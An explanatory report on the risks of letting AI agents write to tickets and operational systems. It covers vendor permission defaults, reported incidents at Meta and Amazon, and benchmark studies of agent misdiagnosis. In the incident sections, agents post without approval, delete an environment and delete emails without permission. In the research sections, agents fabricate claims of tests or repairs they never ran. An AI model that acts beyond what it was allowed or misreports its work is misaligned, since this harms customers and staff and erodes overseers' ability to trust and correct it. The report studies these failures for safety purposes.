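# Risks of giving AI agents write access to tickets and operational systems

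## Tickets, operational systems and what write access allows

A ticket is a record of a problem or request that staff use to coordinate their work. It holds a description, a status, a comment thread and fields for details such as the affected service, urgency and owner. Organisations keep tickets in operational systems, the software they use to run their services, such as incident management tools, workflow and change management software, and hospital patient records. Two well-known ticketing products are ServiceNow and Atlassian's Jira.

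Until recently, only people and fixed rules wrote entries in ticketing and operational systems. Software vendors now let AI agents write them too. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls software tools and reads their results until it ends the task. Write access lets an agent create or change entries, not just read them. The agent can then comment on a ticket, change a field, close the ticket or start an automated procedure.

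An agent can damage a live system directly. Agents also sometimes make wrong entries (false statements, field values or statuses in shared records). A wrong entry causes harm only when a person or program reads it and acts on it, as people at Meta did with an agent's wrong advice. The amount of harm depends on who reads the entry and what it triggers.

### One ticket from alert to closure

Suppose a company sells an online reporting service, and the job that builds its customers' morning reports stops at 02:10 because a database password has expired. Monitoring software detects the missing output, raises an alarm and opens a ticket.

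In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) ran an agent for 17 weeks on the tickets of a data reporting service at Amazon Web Services (AWS). Monitoring software opened 203 of the 232 tickets, and customers opened the other 29. The monitoring software's tickets gave the time of the alarm, the threshold that the measurement had crossed, and a link to a runbook, a page of steps for diagnosing and fixing a known kind of fault. Customers wrote free text. They had a template, but nobody enforced it.

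The engineer on call at night reads the ticket first. In the AWS team, the agent posted its first comment a median of 36 seconds after the ticket arrived, so an engineer who has just woken up will probably find the agent's account of the fault before she has opened a log. She then triages the ticket, deciding how serious the fault is and which team should own it. *ASTRA* (Javaji, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2026), which presents an agent system for telecom fault tickets, surveys research that treats triage, routing to a team, escalation and resolution as separate problems. In a small team at night, one person may do all of them.

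By seven o'clock customers are complaining. Support staff, most of whom cannot read the database logs, rely on the ticket to find out what to tell them. A manager looks at the ticket's severity and status to decide whether to call in more people. Customers typically see only the status and any comments the system shows to outsiders.

The engineer renews the password, reruns the job, writes down the cause and marks the ticket resolved. The ticket is closed once somebody confirms that the reports are correct. In D'Antonio and Xie's data, the weekly average time to resolve an alarm ticket ranged from under a day to almost 13 days, so a wrong comment may stay in an open ticket for that long.

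People and programs continue to read an agent's ticket entry after the fault is fixed. In the AWS team, a second agent started when a ticket was resolved, compared the first agent's comment with what the engineers had done, and added a comment suggesting changes to the runbook. Javaji and colleagues built a system that searches about 130,000 historical tickets for similar faults. Later readers generally find it harder to check an entry than the night engineer did, because the fault is no longer there to examine and the logs may have been deleted.

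### How an agent reaches the system

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it supplies the ticket, instructions and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text that names one tool and fills in its inputs (for example, a search of the report job's logs between 02:00 and 02:15). Ordinary program code carries out the call, adds the result to the text the model reads, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another call.

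D'Antonio and Xie instructed their agent to search the runbook first. It could then choose among tools for searching logs, metrics and its own earlier responses. Its final answer followed a template with a root cause, a confidence level (high, medium or low), supporting evidence and recommended actions. The software posted that answer to the ticket.

Posting a comment or changing a field is an ordinary tool call. The ticketing system checks whether the account behind the call has permission to make the change, but not whether the content is true, so it accepts a comment that names the wrong cause of a problem.

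The account used for the call varies, but it is often the user's own. According to Atlassian's *AI agent guardrails and safety in Jira*, an agent by default acts on behalf of the person behind it and can reach only what that person can reach. If the person cannot comment on a ticket, neither can the agent, according to Atlassian's *Rovo agent permissions and governance* (Rovo is Atlassian's AI product). In ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, the default is a "dynamic user", meaning that the agent takes on the identity and roles of the person or automated trigger that started it.

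The alternative is a service account, a login that belongs to a program. ServiceNow calls its version an "AI user" and gives it fixed roles, which can allow more access than the person who starts the agent has. To connect AWS's operations agent to ServiceNow, the administrator creates a login for it under the user "Problem Administrator", according to AWS's *Connecting ServiceNow*. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that in December 2026 AWS announced a service that gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity.

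Agents that borrow a user's credentials tend to get more access than the task needs, mainly because organisations design roles around people. A senior administrator's role covers everything she might have to do in a year. If she asks an agent to summarise one ticket, the agent inherits the right to close all of them unless somebody has restricted its access. ServiceNow acknowledges the problem and offers a filter that limits which of the user's roles an agent can inherit.

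Service accounts avoid that problem, but their permissions are coarse. For PagerDuty, a product that pages on-call staff, AWS lists "incidents.write" among the minimum permissions its agent requires, and that scope covers incidents in general rather than just comments on one incident. When the AWS agent fails to post its findings to ServiceNow because its login works only within one application, AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent* advises the administrator to clear the checkbox that imposes the restriction. If an organisation's security policy requires the restriction, the fallback is to grant explicit write access to the incident table. Both fixes let the agent post its findings, but both grant broader access than permission to comment on the ticket in question.

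### Six degrees of write access

The table orders write access from the narrowest reach to the widest. Every row uses the example of the expired password, and in each one the agent has wrongly concluded that the database's disk is full.

| Degree of access | Wrong entry or action | Who is misled, or what follows |
|---|---|---|
| Private draft | A draft that only the engineer can see names the full disk as the cause | The engineer, until she checks the disk |
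| Comment | The same sentence stands in the ticket's thread | The engineer on the next shift, and support staff who repeat it to customers |
| Field change | The agent changes the owning team from "database" to "storage" | The ticket moves to a team that cannot fix it, and the database team stops seeing it |
| Status change | The agent marks the ticket resolved because disk use looks normal | The manager believes the outage is over, and the ticket drops off the list of open work |
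| Starting an automated workflow | The agent starts the procedure that tells customers their reports are ready | Customers download yesterday's figures and use them |
| Changing the live system | The agent enlarges the disk and restarts the database | The restart interrupts everyone using the database, and the password is still expired |

In Jira, only the person who assigned work to an AI agent can see its output, according to Atlassian's *Collaborate on work items with AI agents*. That person has to open a draft comment, edit it if necessary and save it before colleagues can read it. AWS's agent has no such step. AWS says that once the agent is connected to ServiceNow, it posts its findings, root causes and mitigation plans straight into the comments of the ticket that started it.

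The AWS team's experience gives a real example of a wrong entry at the low end. The agent recommended a new runbook step to check a log file that did not exist in that context, because it had over-generalised from another service's runbook. D'Antonio and Xie report that a reviewer rejected the step, so it never reached the runbook. But the agent made its suggestions as ticket comments, so the ticket itself presumably kept the mistake.

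The degrees of write access also overlap. ServiceNow has an agent that writes up how an incident was resolved. ServiceNow's *Use an AI agent action* gives an example of a workflow that runs this agent in supervised mode, pauses while a support user reviews the result, and then uses the text for further tasks such as notification emails. If an administrator chooses autonomous mode instead, a false sentence about the incident's cause can go from the ticket into outgoing email without anyone having read it.

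An agent that can only comment on tickets can still cause harm through the people who read its comments. It cannot restart a database, but an engineer with permission to do so may restart it because a comment says to. The worst outcome of a comment is therefore limited by its readers' permissions rather than the agent's.

### The severity label, a word that acts

A text-only write, such as a comment or summary, changes only what people and programs later read. A state-changing write, such as a new status, priority or owner, changes what the system or its staff do next. In the table, the draft and the comment are text-only, while the field change and every row below it are state-changing.

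The severity label is hard to place on either side of this border. It is a single word or number that seems only to describe the problem, but many organisations page an engineer for the highest severity and leave the lowest in a queue until morning. Many also tie the label to a service-level agreement, a promise to respond or repair within a set time, so raising it starts a shorter deadline. If the agent rates the failed report job too high, an engineer may be woken unnecessarily, while too low a rating may mean that nobody looks at the problem until customers complain.

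Programs read these labels as well. One of AWS's routing examples includes an urgency of 1 among the conditions that decide which agent set-up receives a ServiceNow ticket. AWS's *Document history* records that in November 2026 AWS added filters that use priority to decide which investigations are reported to a connected Slack channel or PagerDuty account. The example in Atlassian's *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira* matters more for safety, because an automation rule sorts open security tickets by severity every morning and sends low-risk, reversible fixes to a coding agent and high-severity ones to an engineer. A severity label that is too low would take the engineer out of the decision.

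So setting a severity label is a state-changing write when a rule or standing procedure uses the label as input, and a text-only write otherwise. This depends on the system's configuration rather than the type of field, and the configuration can change without anyone touching the agent. For example, an administrator who adds an automation rule may turn a previously harmless label into a trigger. Even a comment can be a state-changing write. In Jira, a person can start an agent by @-mentioning it in a comment, according to Atlassian's documentation.

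### Products and their defaults in 2026

All four large makers discussed here offered agents with write access in 2026. The approvals that AWS and Microsoft require by default are for changes to live systems, and both companies restrict comments and messages much less.

AWS sold its agent as AWS DevOps Agent for most of the year. In December it introduced a successor, AWS Ops Agent, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026). The agent can comment on tickets through its ServiceNow connection. AWS added the ability to change resources later, on 25 August 2026, as part of "directed actions", which are operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. According to AWS's *What's new*, read-only actions are available by default, while actions that create or modify resources are off by default.

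In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, Takayama (2026) tested the feature three days after its release. He had to register a role for the agent and switch the feature on, and the agent still asked for his approval before each change. It repaired a broken network route after he approved the change, but it could not restore a missing firewall rule because that operation was not on AWS's list of supported actions. The ready-made role is broad because AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) allows every action outside nine services, most of which handle accounts and identities. Takayama explains that AWS treats the role as an upper limit and narrows each session to the operation that the person approved. In November, AWS extended directed actions to ServiceNow and PagerDuty.

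Atlassian says that by default anyone in an organisation can create a Rovo agent and everyone can use it, within their own permissions. Jira's service desk version also has an agent called Request Resolver, and an administrator chooses its mode for each type of request. In supervised mode, it proposes a plan and waits for a team member to start it. In autonomous mode, it assigns itself the ticket and begins. In both modes it pauses at steps where it has low confidence, and Atlassian's *Execution modes in Request Resolver* lists closing tickets and sending external emails as possible examples.

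ServiceNow ships its service-management workflows as read-only. *Important considerations for using Now Assist for IT Service Management (ITSM)* says that to run a workflow autonomously, an administrator has to copy it, activate the copy and its agents, and switch on the triggers. Newly activated installations also block everyone from starting an agent until an administrator grants access. Older installations that upgrade do not get this setting unless an administrator opts in. ServiceNow stresses that the setting controls only who may start an agent, not what the agent may do.

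Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs services on Azure, the company's cloud. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes two modes. In Review mode, the agent proposes an action and an administrator approves or denies it. In Autonomous mode, the agent acts and reports afterwards. The approval requirement covers only operations on Azure infrastructure, such as restarting a server. Unless the customer adds separate controls, the agent sends emails and posts to Teams, Microsoft's chat product, based on its own reasoning and the customer's instructions. It can therefore send a whole team a false statement about an outage without approval, even in Review mode.

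New agents start in Review mode. Incident response plans, the settings that tell the agent how to handle incoming incidents, start in Autonomous mode, although Microsoft recommends Review for incidents in production. According to Microsoft's *Run modes*, an agent that lacks the permissions for an action asks for temporary access on behalf of a user. That user's permissions therefore matter here too.

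## Two incidents in which people acted on an agent's wrong advice

In March 2026, Meta and Amazon each confirmed an incident that occurred after an engineer followed wrong advice from an AI tool. At Meta, employees gained access to data they had no right to see. At Amazon, the retail website or app had an outage. In both cases a person changed the live system, and neither company reports that the tool itself did so.

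### A forum answer at Meta

The Information, a technology news site, first reported the Meta incident, based on internal messages and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. Tracy Clayton, a Meta spokesperson, compared the agent to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that takes actions on its user's behalf. The agent posted an answer under the original question without the engineer's approval.

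According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), an AI agent's answer should have gone only to the engineer who requested it, but an employee read it on a forum and followed it. The advice was wrong, and for almost two hours Meta employees could open company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its severity scale.

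Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* identifies the employee who followed the advice as the one who had asked the question. If that is right, the employee had needed help with the problem and would probably have struggled to spot a mistake in the answer.

According to Engadget, Meta's internal report mentioned other, unspecified issues that also led to the breach. The system presumably had a weakness of its own if one employee could expose sensitive data by following one piece of advice. Meta said that nobody mishandled user data. A source also said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access or made the data public, which Engadget suggests may have been luck.

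Clayton told The Verge that a disclaimer in the footer marked the reply as automated, and that the employee's response in the thread showed they understood this. Such a disclaimer identifies the source of the advice but does not show whether anyone has tested it. The employee may have acted on the advice anyway because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, though a single incident cannot establish that.

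This happened on a forum, where questions, unlike tickets, normally have no severity label, assigned owner or repair deadline, so the agent's reply could not have rerouted work or taken an outage off a manager's list. But a comment on a ticket could cause harm in the same way, since the agent only posted text and a reader used their own permissions to act on it. The risk may be greater with a ticket, because its reader is often trying to end an outage quickly.

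It is unclear why the agent was able to post. Meta's tool may have had an approval step that failed because of a software fault, or the agent may have had permission to post without waiting for approval. The Information and The Verge both called the agent "rogue" in their headlines, which would be misleading in the second case because the agent would have been using an ability that somebody at Meta had given it.

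### An outdated wiki at Amazon

The Amazon case became public during an argument about AI-written code. On 10 March 2026, Amazon's retail business held a meeting about a series of outages. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the incidents' characteristics. Earlier that month, Amazon's website and shopping app had failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not complete purchases or check prices. Amazon blamed a faulty software deployment.

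Amazon replied in a public statement that the meeting had reviewed a few unrelated outages from a single week, only one of which involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had "inferred" from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called this a user error and said that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have.

Reporters who saw internal documents described a broader role for AI than Amazon did. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts Amazon's denial with reports by the Financial Times and the business channel CNBC. Several of the documents came from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the retail site's infrastructure. The table lists the main points of disagreement.

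| Point | What the press reported | What Amazon says |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in the outages | Financial Times: the briefing note linked a trend of incidents to AI-assisted changes, among other factors | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| Approval | Financial Times: junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes | Amazon introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools |
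| Safeguards | CNBC, cited by Roytburg: Treadwell wrote that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for generative AI, and planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop | Amazon has addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance |
| The meeting | Financial Times: Treadwell asked staff to attend a meeting that is normally optional | It was a regular weekly operations meeting |

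Both sides of the first disagreement could be right. The briefing note described a trend over months, which Roytburg says began in the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's count of one covers outages within a single week. The two sides also use different terms. An engineer who makes a change on an AI tool's advice has arguably made an "AI-assisted change" even if the tool wrote no code, so the wiki incident could count towards the trend in the note and still be consistent with Amazon's denial.

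The disagreement over approval is harder to resolve. NDTV, an Indian news broadcaster, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers must get two reviews and document their changes before deployment. If those rules apply to all changes, they do not contradict Amazon's denial, which concerns rules for engineers who use AI tools. The Financial Times, however, reported a sign-off rule specifically for AI-assisted changes. Amazon says the newspaper corrected some of its initial assertions but does not say which ones.

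Somebody also removed the reference to generative AI from the briefing document before the meeting. Roytburg credits that finding to the Financial Times, while Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, credits it to CNBC. Amazon may have found that the first draft overstated AI's role, or it may have wanted to avoid an embarrassing admission, but the deletion alone does not favour either explanation.

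Amazon says that the cause of the one AI-related incident was "unrelated to AI", but also that the engineer was following an AI tool's inaccurate advice. These claims are consistent only under a very narrow meaning of "cause", which includes the engineer's decision and the missing limits on its effects but excludes the advice that prompted the decision. The facts Amazon gives show that the tool's advice contributed to the outage.

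The word "inferred" could mean that the tool reported the wiki accurately, in which case the page was wrong and a person reading it could have made the same mistake. It could also mean that the tool drew a conclusion that even the old page did not support. Updating the wiki would fix the first problem but not necessarily the second. Amazon's phrase "updated internal guidance" could refer to the wiki page or to instructions for engineers.

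It is also unclear whether the tool was an agent. Amazon calls it "an AI tool", but Roytburg quotes the same passage as saying "an agent". Amazon's description fits an assistant that searches a wiki and answers one question as well as it fits a model that works through a task in a loop.

### What write permission added

At Meta, an answer meant for one person reached another because the agent could post to the forum. If the agent had only been able to read the forum, the engineer would have received the same wrong answer in private. She could then have tested it, discarded it or asked the agent how it had reached its conclusion. But if she had pasted it into the forum unchanged, the incident would probably have unfolded in much the same way.

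The Verge says it is unclear whether the engineer planned to post the answer publicly. Write permission removed a chance to catch the error, but nobody outside Meta can say how good that chance was, because it depended on how much the engineer knew about the problem and how carefully she would have read the answer.

Write permission also changed what the reader knew about the answer. The engineer knew what she had asked the agent to do and could question it further. The employee on the forum saw a finished answer in a place where people normally post answers they are willing to vouch for. The footer partly corrected the impression that someone had vouched for this one, but an employee who wanted to know whether a colleague had checked it would have had to ask.

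Neither Amazon nor the press has reported that the tool posted anything to a shared record. According to Amazon, the engineer acted on the tool's advice. The error came from a shared record, an outdated wiki page that the tool drew on. Removing the tool's write access would not have prevented this incident. A read-only agent may still give harmful advice if the person it advises has permission to change an important system.

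Both incidents are therefore limited as evidence about write access. The Meta case is evidence that posting can spread bad advice beyond the person who asked for it, but bad advice can also do damage without being posted, as in the Amazon case. Write access mainly increases the number of people who might act on a wrong answer, and it can let an agent post the answer before anyone has read it.

### The Kiro outage, in which the tool changed the system

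Reuters relayed a Financial Times report of 20 February 2026 about an outage in December 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Engineers had reportedly allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to make certain changes itself, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set-up in which the service ran. This reportedly interrupted the service for 13 hours. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* says the Financial Times based its account on four people familiar with the matter.

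Amazon disputes the importance of the event as well as its cause. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of the company's 39 geographic regions. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that the region was one of two in mainland China. Amazon says no customers contacted it about the interruption.

If the Financial Times' account is correct, Kiro acted on the system directly and the service stopped, without anyone having to believe something false. The staff could tell that something had broken, whereas the wrong advice at Meta looked like an ordinary answer until somebody followed it. Direct damage can be larger and harder to undo, but people tend to notice it sooner than they notice plausible but wrong advice.

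The Verge mentions a similar case at Meta a month before the forum incident. An employee asked an OpenClaw agent to sort through her inbox, and it deleted emails without permission.

Amazon attributes the AWS outage to a misconfigured role, the set of permissions attached to an account. Engadget quotes the company as saying that Kiro by default requests authorisation before taking any action, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* adds that two people normally have to sign off Kiro's changes, but that Kiro had its operator's permissions. The engineer's excess access therefore passed to Kiro, as it can with any agent that borrows a user's credentials.

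The misconfigured role explains why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. Amazon points out that an engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted it, but an experienced engineer might have looked for a smaller repair first. Amazon's explanation and the Financial Times' account therefore concern different steps, and the outage required both.

The Financial Times reported that AWS had suffered two incidents involving its AI tools, but Amazon disputes the second. According to The Decoder, Amazon first said that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". In a later public statement, which Engadget reproduces, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Those two answers could both be true if the event affected something outside AWS, but Amazon has not described it.

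### Human error or AI error

Both companies put the main blame on people. Clayton told The Verge that Meta's agent took no technical action beyond posting inaccurate advice, which a human could also have done. Clayton also said the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had "known better, or did other checks". Amazon called the Kiro outage "user error, not AI error" and the involvement of an AI tool a "coincidence", saying that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem.

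The companies are right that people can make these mistakes without AI. Employees post untested answers on forums, and engineers delete things they should have kept. Finding out whether agents make such mistakes more likely would require comparing how often people and agents give wrong advice on similar questions, and how often readers follow the advice of each. According to The Decoder, Amazon said it had not seen evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it did not say how thoroughly it had looked.

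The Verge replies to Meta that a person might have tested the advice further and made a more complete judgement before sharing it. This is the better argument about the forum incident because it concerns the step that the agent skipped. A colleague who answers a question in public usually has some reputation at stake and some sense of what would happen if the answer were wrong. However, a busy colleague could have posted the same answer after a quick search, and the engineer who requested the analysis had turned to an agent rather than working out the answer herself.

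In Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, Andrew Philp of the enterprise AI consultancy TrendAI argues that agents focus on outcomes and lack the context to work out the consequences of their actions. He questions whether companies should give them as much freedom as an experienced developer. His criticism applies more to Kiro, which could delete a working environment, than to Meta's agent, which could only post a reply.

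The companies' interests may bias their accounts. GeekWire, a technology news site, notes that AWS sells agentic tools as well as using them, so a story about outages caused by AI is particularly unwelcome. GeekWire also points out that the original Financial Times story had already included Amazon's main defence. The Financial Times relied heavily on unnamed employees, including a senior AWS employee who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", according to Engadget. These employees may know more than a spokesperson can admit, but readers cannot check what they saw or whether they have a grievance.

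"User error" can also describe a habit that the tools encourage. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they stopped reviewing code. If that is common, missed checks are partly a result of how a company introduces its tools, and blaming the last person to touch the system doesn't fix the cause. Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership set a target of 80 percent weekly use for Kiro and tracked adoption closely. Such a target encourages engineers to use the tool but doesn't by itself encourage them to check its output.

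After the Kiro outage, Amazon added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. A second reviewer can stop a bad change whether a person or a tool proposed it, so Amazon could act without first settling who or what was to blame.

Meta has not published the advice or identified the additional issues in its incident report, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the exposure was due to the advice and how much to weak access controls. Amazon has not said which outage involved the wiki, what the tool advised or what the engineer changed, so they also cannot tell whether the advice contributed to the nearly six-hour failure. Neither company has published how often its engineers follow AI advice without incident, so outsiders cannot calculate an error rate from the three bad outcomes.

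## How agents misread tickets and system data

The public accounts of the Meta and Amazon incidents reveal little about how the wrong advice arose. Researchers can learn more by breaking a test system on purpose, giving an agent a ticket about it, and comparing the agent's diagnosis with the fault they introduced. In one such test on small networks, agents nearly always found a real fault when the ticket was accurate. They did worse when nothing was wrong, and worse still when the ticket was vague.

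### Five sources of a false conclusion

An agent can reach a false conclusion in at least five ways. The table shows how each could lead the agent to post a wrong comment on the ticket for the failed report job, which stopped because a database password had expired.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | The agent has the right data but draws a false conclusion from it | A graph shows that 92% of the disk is free. The agent reads this as 92% full and blames the disk |
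| Fabrication | The agent states something it never observed | The agent writes that it tested the password successfully, but it ran no such test |
| Stale document | The agent relies on a page that used to be right | According to an old runbook page, the password never expires, so the agent rules it out |
| False premise | The agent accepts a mistaken claim in the ticket | A customer writes that the disk is full, and the agent repeats this without looking at the disk |
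| Wrong decision | The agent has adequate data but chooses badly | The agent finds the expired password, then recommends restarting the database instead of renewing the password |

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, separate misreading, fabrication and wrong decisions in much the same way. They count an error as a misreading if the agent misread or dropped an observation in its input, and as a fabrication if the agent asserted something it had not observed. In one of their examples, agents gave a tool the placeholder "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" instead of a real access key, and the tool reported success.

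These sources of error are worth separating because no single check catches them all. An engineer who looks at the disk graph will spot the misreading, and a list of the agent's tool calls will show that it never ran the test. Neither check helps with the old runbook page, because the agent reported its contents accurately, so catching that error takes someone who knows that the password rules have changed.

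Amazon's outdated wiki may be an example of a stale document. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang et al., 2025), which covers how to operate AI agents, lists noisy or outdated material from a document database among the causes of faulty reasoning. None of the error rates below is specific to outdated documents, so it is unclear how often such documents mislead agents in practice.

A false premise may be an honest mistake, or an attacker may have planted it. An agent can also fabricate claims about its own work, such as reporting a repair it never made.

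### Reporting a fault in a healthy network

People sometimes open tickets about systems that are working properly. An agent over-diagnoses when it responds by reporting a fault in a healthy device. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens, using 200 scenarios on eight emulated networks. The routers and computers ran real networking software, so the agents could probe them much as they would a physical network.

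In 80 scenarios, the researchers introduced a fault and described its symptoms accurately in the ticket. In another 72, the network was healthy but the ticket reported a fault. In the remaining 48, the fault was real, but the ticket attributed it to a healthy device in 24 scenarios and gave the wrong cause in the other 24.

Each agent received the ticket, an overview of the network and 22 tools, including one that checked whether one computer could reach another. It could not open the configuration files, so it had to work out the network's settings by probing. Its diagnosis had to state whether there was a fault, so the agent could answer that nothing was wrong.

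Tseng and colleagues compared three agents:

- Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6.
- SADE, which used the same model and tools but added playbooks for different families of network fault.
- ReAct, a basic loop that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, running on GPT-5.

Each agent ran all 200 scenarios three times, for 1,800 runs in total. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, scored the diagnoses from 0 to 1, with 70% of the score for a correct diagnosis and 30% for explanation quality. The table shows the mean scores for runs that produced an answer.

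| Ticket | Scenarios | SADE | Claude Code | ReAct | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80 | 0.912 | 0.942 | 0.941 | 0.932 |
| Real fault, wrong device blamed | 24 | 0.948 | 0.993 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| Real fault, wrong cause given | 24 | 0.901 | 0.981 | 0.850 | 0.911 |
| Healthy network, fault reported | 72 | 0.745 | 0.870 | 0.848 | 0.820 |

The agents handled misleading tickets about real faults roughly as well as accurate ones. A real fault leaves traces, such as a stopped program or a missing route, and the agents' tests found these regardless of what the user had blamed. Scores fell on healthy networks, where SADE reported a fault in 24% of its answered runs, ReAct in 16% and Claude Code in 11%.

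According to Tseng and colleagues, the agents tested the symptom the user had reported and correctly concluded that it was absent. They then kept probing until they found a real but harmless condition in the network, and reported that as the cause. For example, an agent might discover that one office cannot reach another and call this the fault, although the network's owner had blocked the connection on purpose.

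An agent can stop and report a real fault as soon as it finds one, but it has no natural stopping point when the network is healthy. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked a criterion for deciding from the evidence that no fault exists.

SADE's playbooks probably made this worse by giving it more things to look for. They also brought no visible benefit on real faults, where plain Claude Code scored higher with the same model. SADE had the highest reasoning score on healthy networks, which partly measures whether the agent's observations support its claims. That average includes runs in which SADE correctly found no fault, but it suggests that a false diagnosis may contain mostly true observations. An engineer could confirm each observation and still miss the error.

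The way users phrase their requests may also contribute. Tseng and colleagues give six wordings of one false report. In the standard version, the user ends by asking the agent to confirm the fault, and in the others the user asks for a repair, but the user never asks whether there is a fault at all.

### One false report in two wordings

Tseng and colleagues tested how much wording matters by rewriting each of the 72 false reports in five other styles and running every agent twice on each rewrite. The network stayed the same. The table compares two rewrites of one ticket, in which users complain that their gateway, the router that connects them to other networks, keeps dropping out. In fact, a test from one of their computers reached the gateway without any loss.

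| Part of the ticket | Definite wording | Vague wording |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the problem | Location C, computers PC11 to PC14 | "All four of us" |
| What stops responding | The gateway at 192.168.200.1 | "The gateway thing" |
| Suspected cause | The site's router port is "obviously failing" | Something "must be going wrong, but I don't know what" |
| Request | Fix or restart whatever is at that address | Look at whatever handles the gateway |
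| Over-diagnosis across all 72 tickets in this style | 16% of answered runs | 47% of answered runs |

The user's definite claim is false, but an agent can check the port, find it working and reject the explanation. The vague ticket contains nothing specific enough to disprove, so the agent has more freedom to settle on a different explanation.

The two versions differ in certainty and detail, and Tseng and colleagues measured the effects of these separately. When they removed the user's certainty but kept the names and addresses, over-diagnosis rose from 16% to 35%. Removing the names and addresses as well raised it to 47%. But the uncertain version also left out the request for a particular repair, so the loss of certainty may not explain the whole rise to 35%.

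The effect of vague wording varied widely between agents. Claude Code's rate went from 7% with the definite wording to 74% with the vague one, and in 49% of its runs on the vague tickets it used up its 20 turns without giving an answer. SADE's rate rose only from 20% to 34%. Claude Code was the best of the three with the definite wording and the worst with the vague one, so a company that tested it only on well-written tickets would get a misleading impression.

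Less vague tickets did less harm. Tseng and colleagues also wrote tickets in the style of a hesitant novice, who suggested no cause but included nearly as many checkable details as the user with the definite claim. Over-diagnosis was 31% for these tickets, and 28% when the novice sounded confident and demanding but gave the same details. Confident false claims were slightly safer here, although research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, might suggest they would be more dangerous.

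How far to trust an agent's diagnosis may therefore depend on where the ticket came from. Tickets from monitoring software, which made up most of those in the AWS team's study, contain details that an agent can check, while customers' free text is more likely to resemble the vague version.

Tseng and colleagues wrote the tickets themselves, because real helpdesk reports are hard to obtain, and deliberately included many false ones, so these percentages don't measure how often agents over-diagnose at work. If one real ticket in ten concerned a healthy network, the agents' average over-diagnosis rate of 17% on standard tickets would produce fewer than two false diagnoses per 100 tickets, and a rate of 47% would produce almost five.

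The scores also come from a language model, and for 8% of the combinations of scenario and agent, the score changed by at least 0.5 between runs. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that three agents, all with the same limit on turns, are a small sample of possible designs.

### Evidence that agents did not use

The agents in FaulT-Bench reported faults even after their own tests had contradicted the ticket. Wang, Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, though the tasks were general question answering and programming, not work on tickets.

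For each run, the researchers identified the earliest error that led to the failure, then checked whether the record contained evidence contradicting it before the agents gave their final output. It did in 68 runs (72%). In 88% of those 68 runs, no agent acted on the evidence.

In 41 runs, the most common case, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but didn't change what it was doing. For instance, an agent responsible for verification noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs, and those runs also failed.

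An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 29 runs, and 34 runs included some response, usually a retry or a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem, so the problem returned in a different form.

Wrong decisions were the most common original error (40 runs), followed by fabrications (25) and misread or dropped observations (10). In another 10 runs, a managing agent garbled its group's task or substituted a different one, so the group never saw the real question. This is much like a ticket with a false premise, except that the ticket comes from another agent.

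Misread observations also took longer than fabrications to lead to failure. In Who&When, the larger of the study's two collections of runs, the median gap between error and failure was 8.5 steps for a misreading and 5 for a fabrication. Wang, Wen and colleagues explain that agents tend to accept and report a fabricated fact within a few turns, but keep working from a misread observation for longer. An agent with write access might therefore make several entries based on a misreading before anyone sees an obviously wrong result.

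That comparison is weak, though, because it rests on 10 misreadings and 25 fabrications, and the two kinds of error came largely from different systems. Based on the study's percentages, about 23 of the fabrications occurred in CaptainAgent, whose runs had a median length of 9 steps. Runs of Magentic-One, the other system in that collection, had a median of 33. The fabrications may have surfaced sooner because the runs were shorter.

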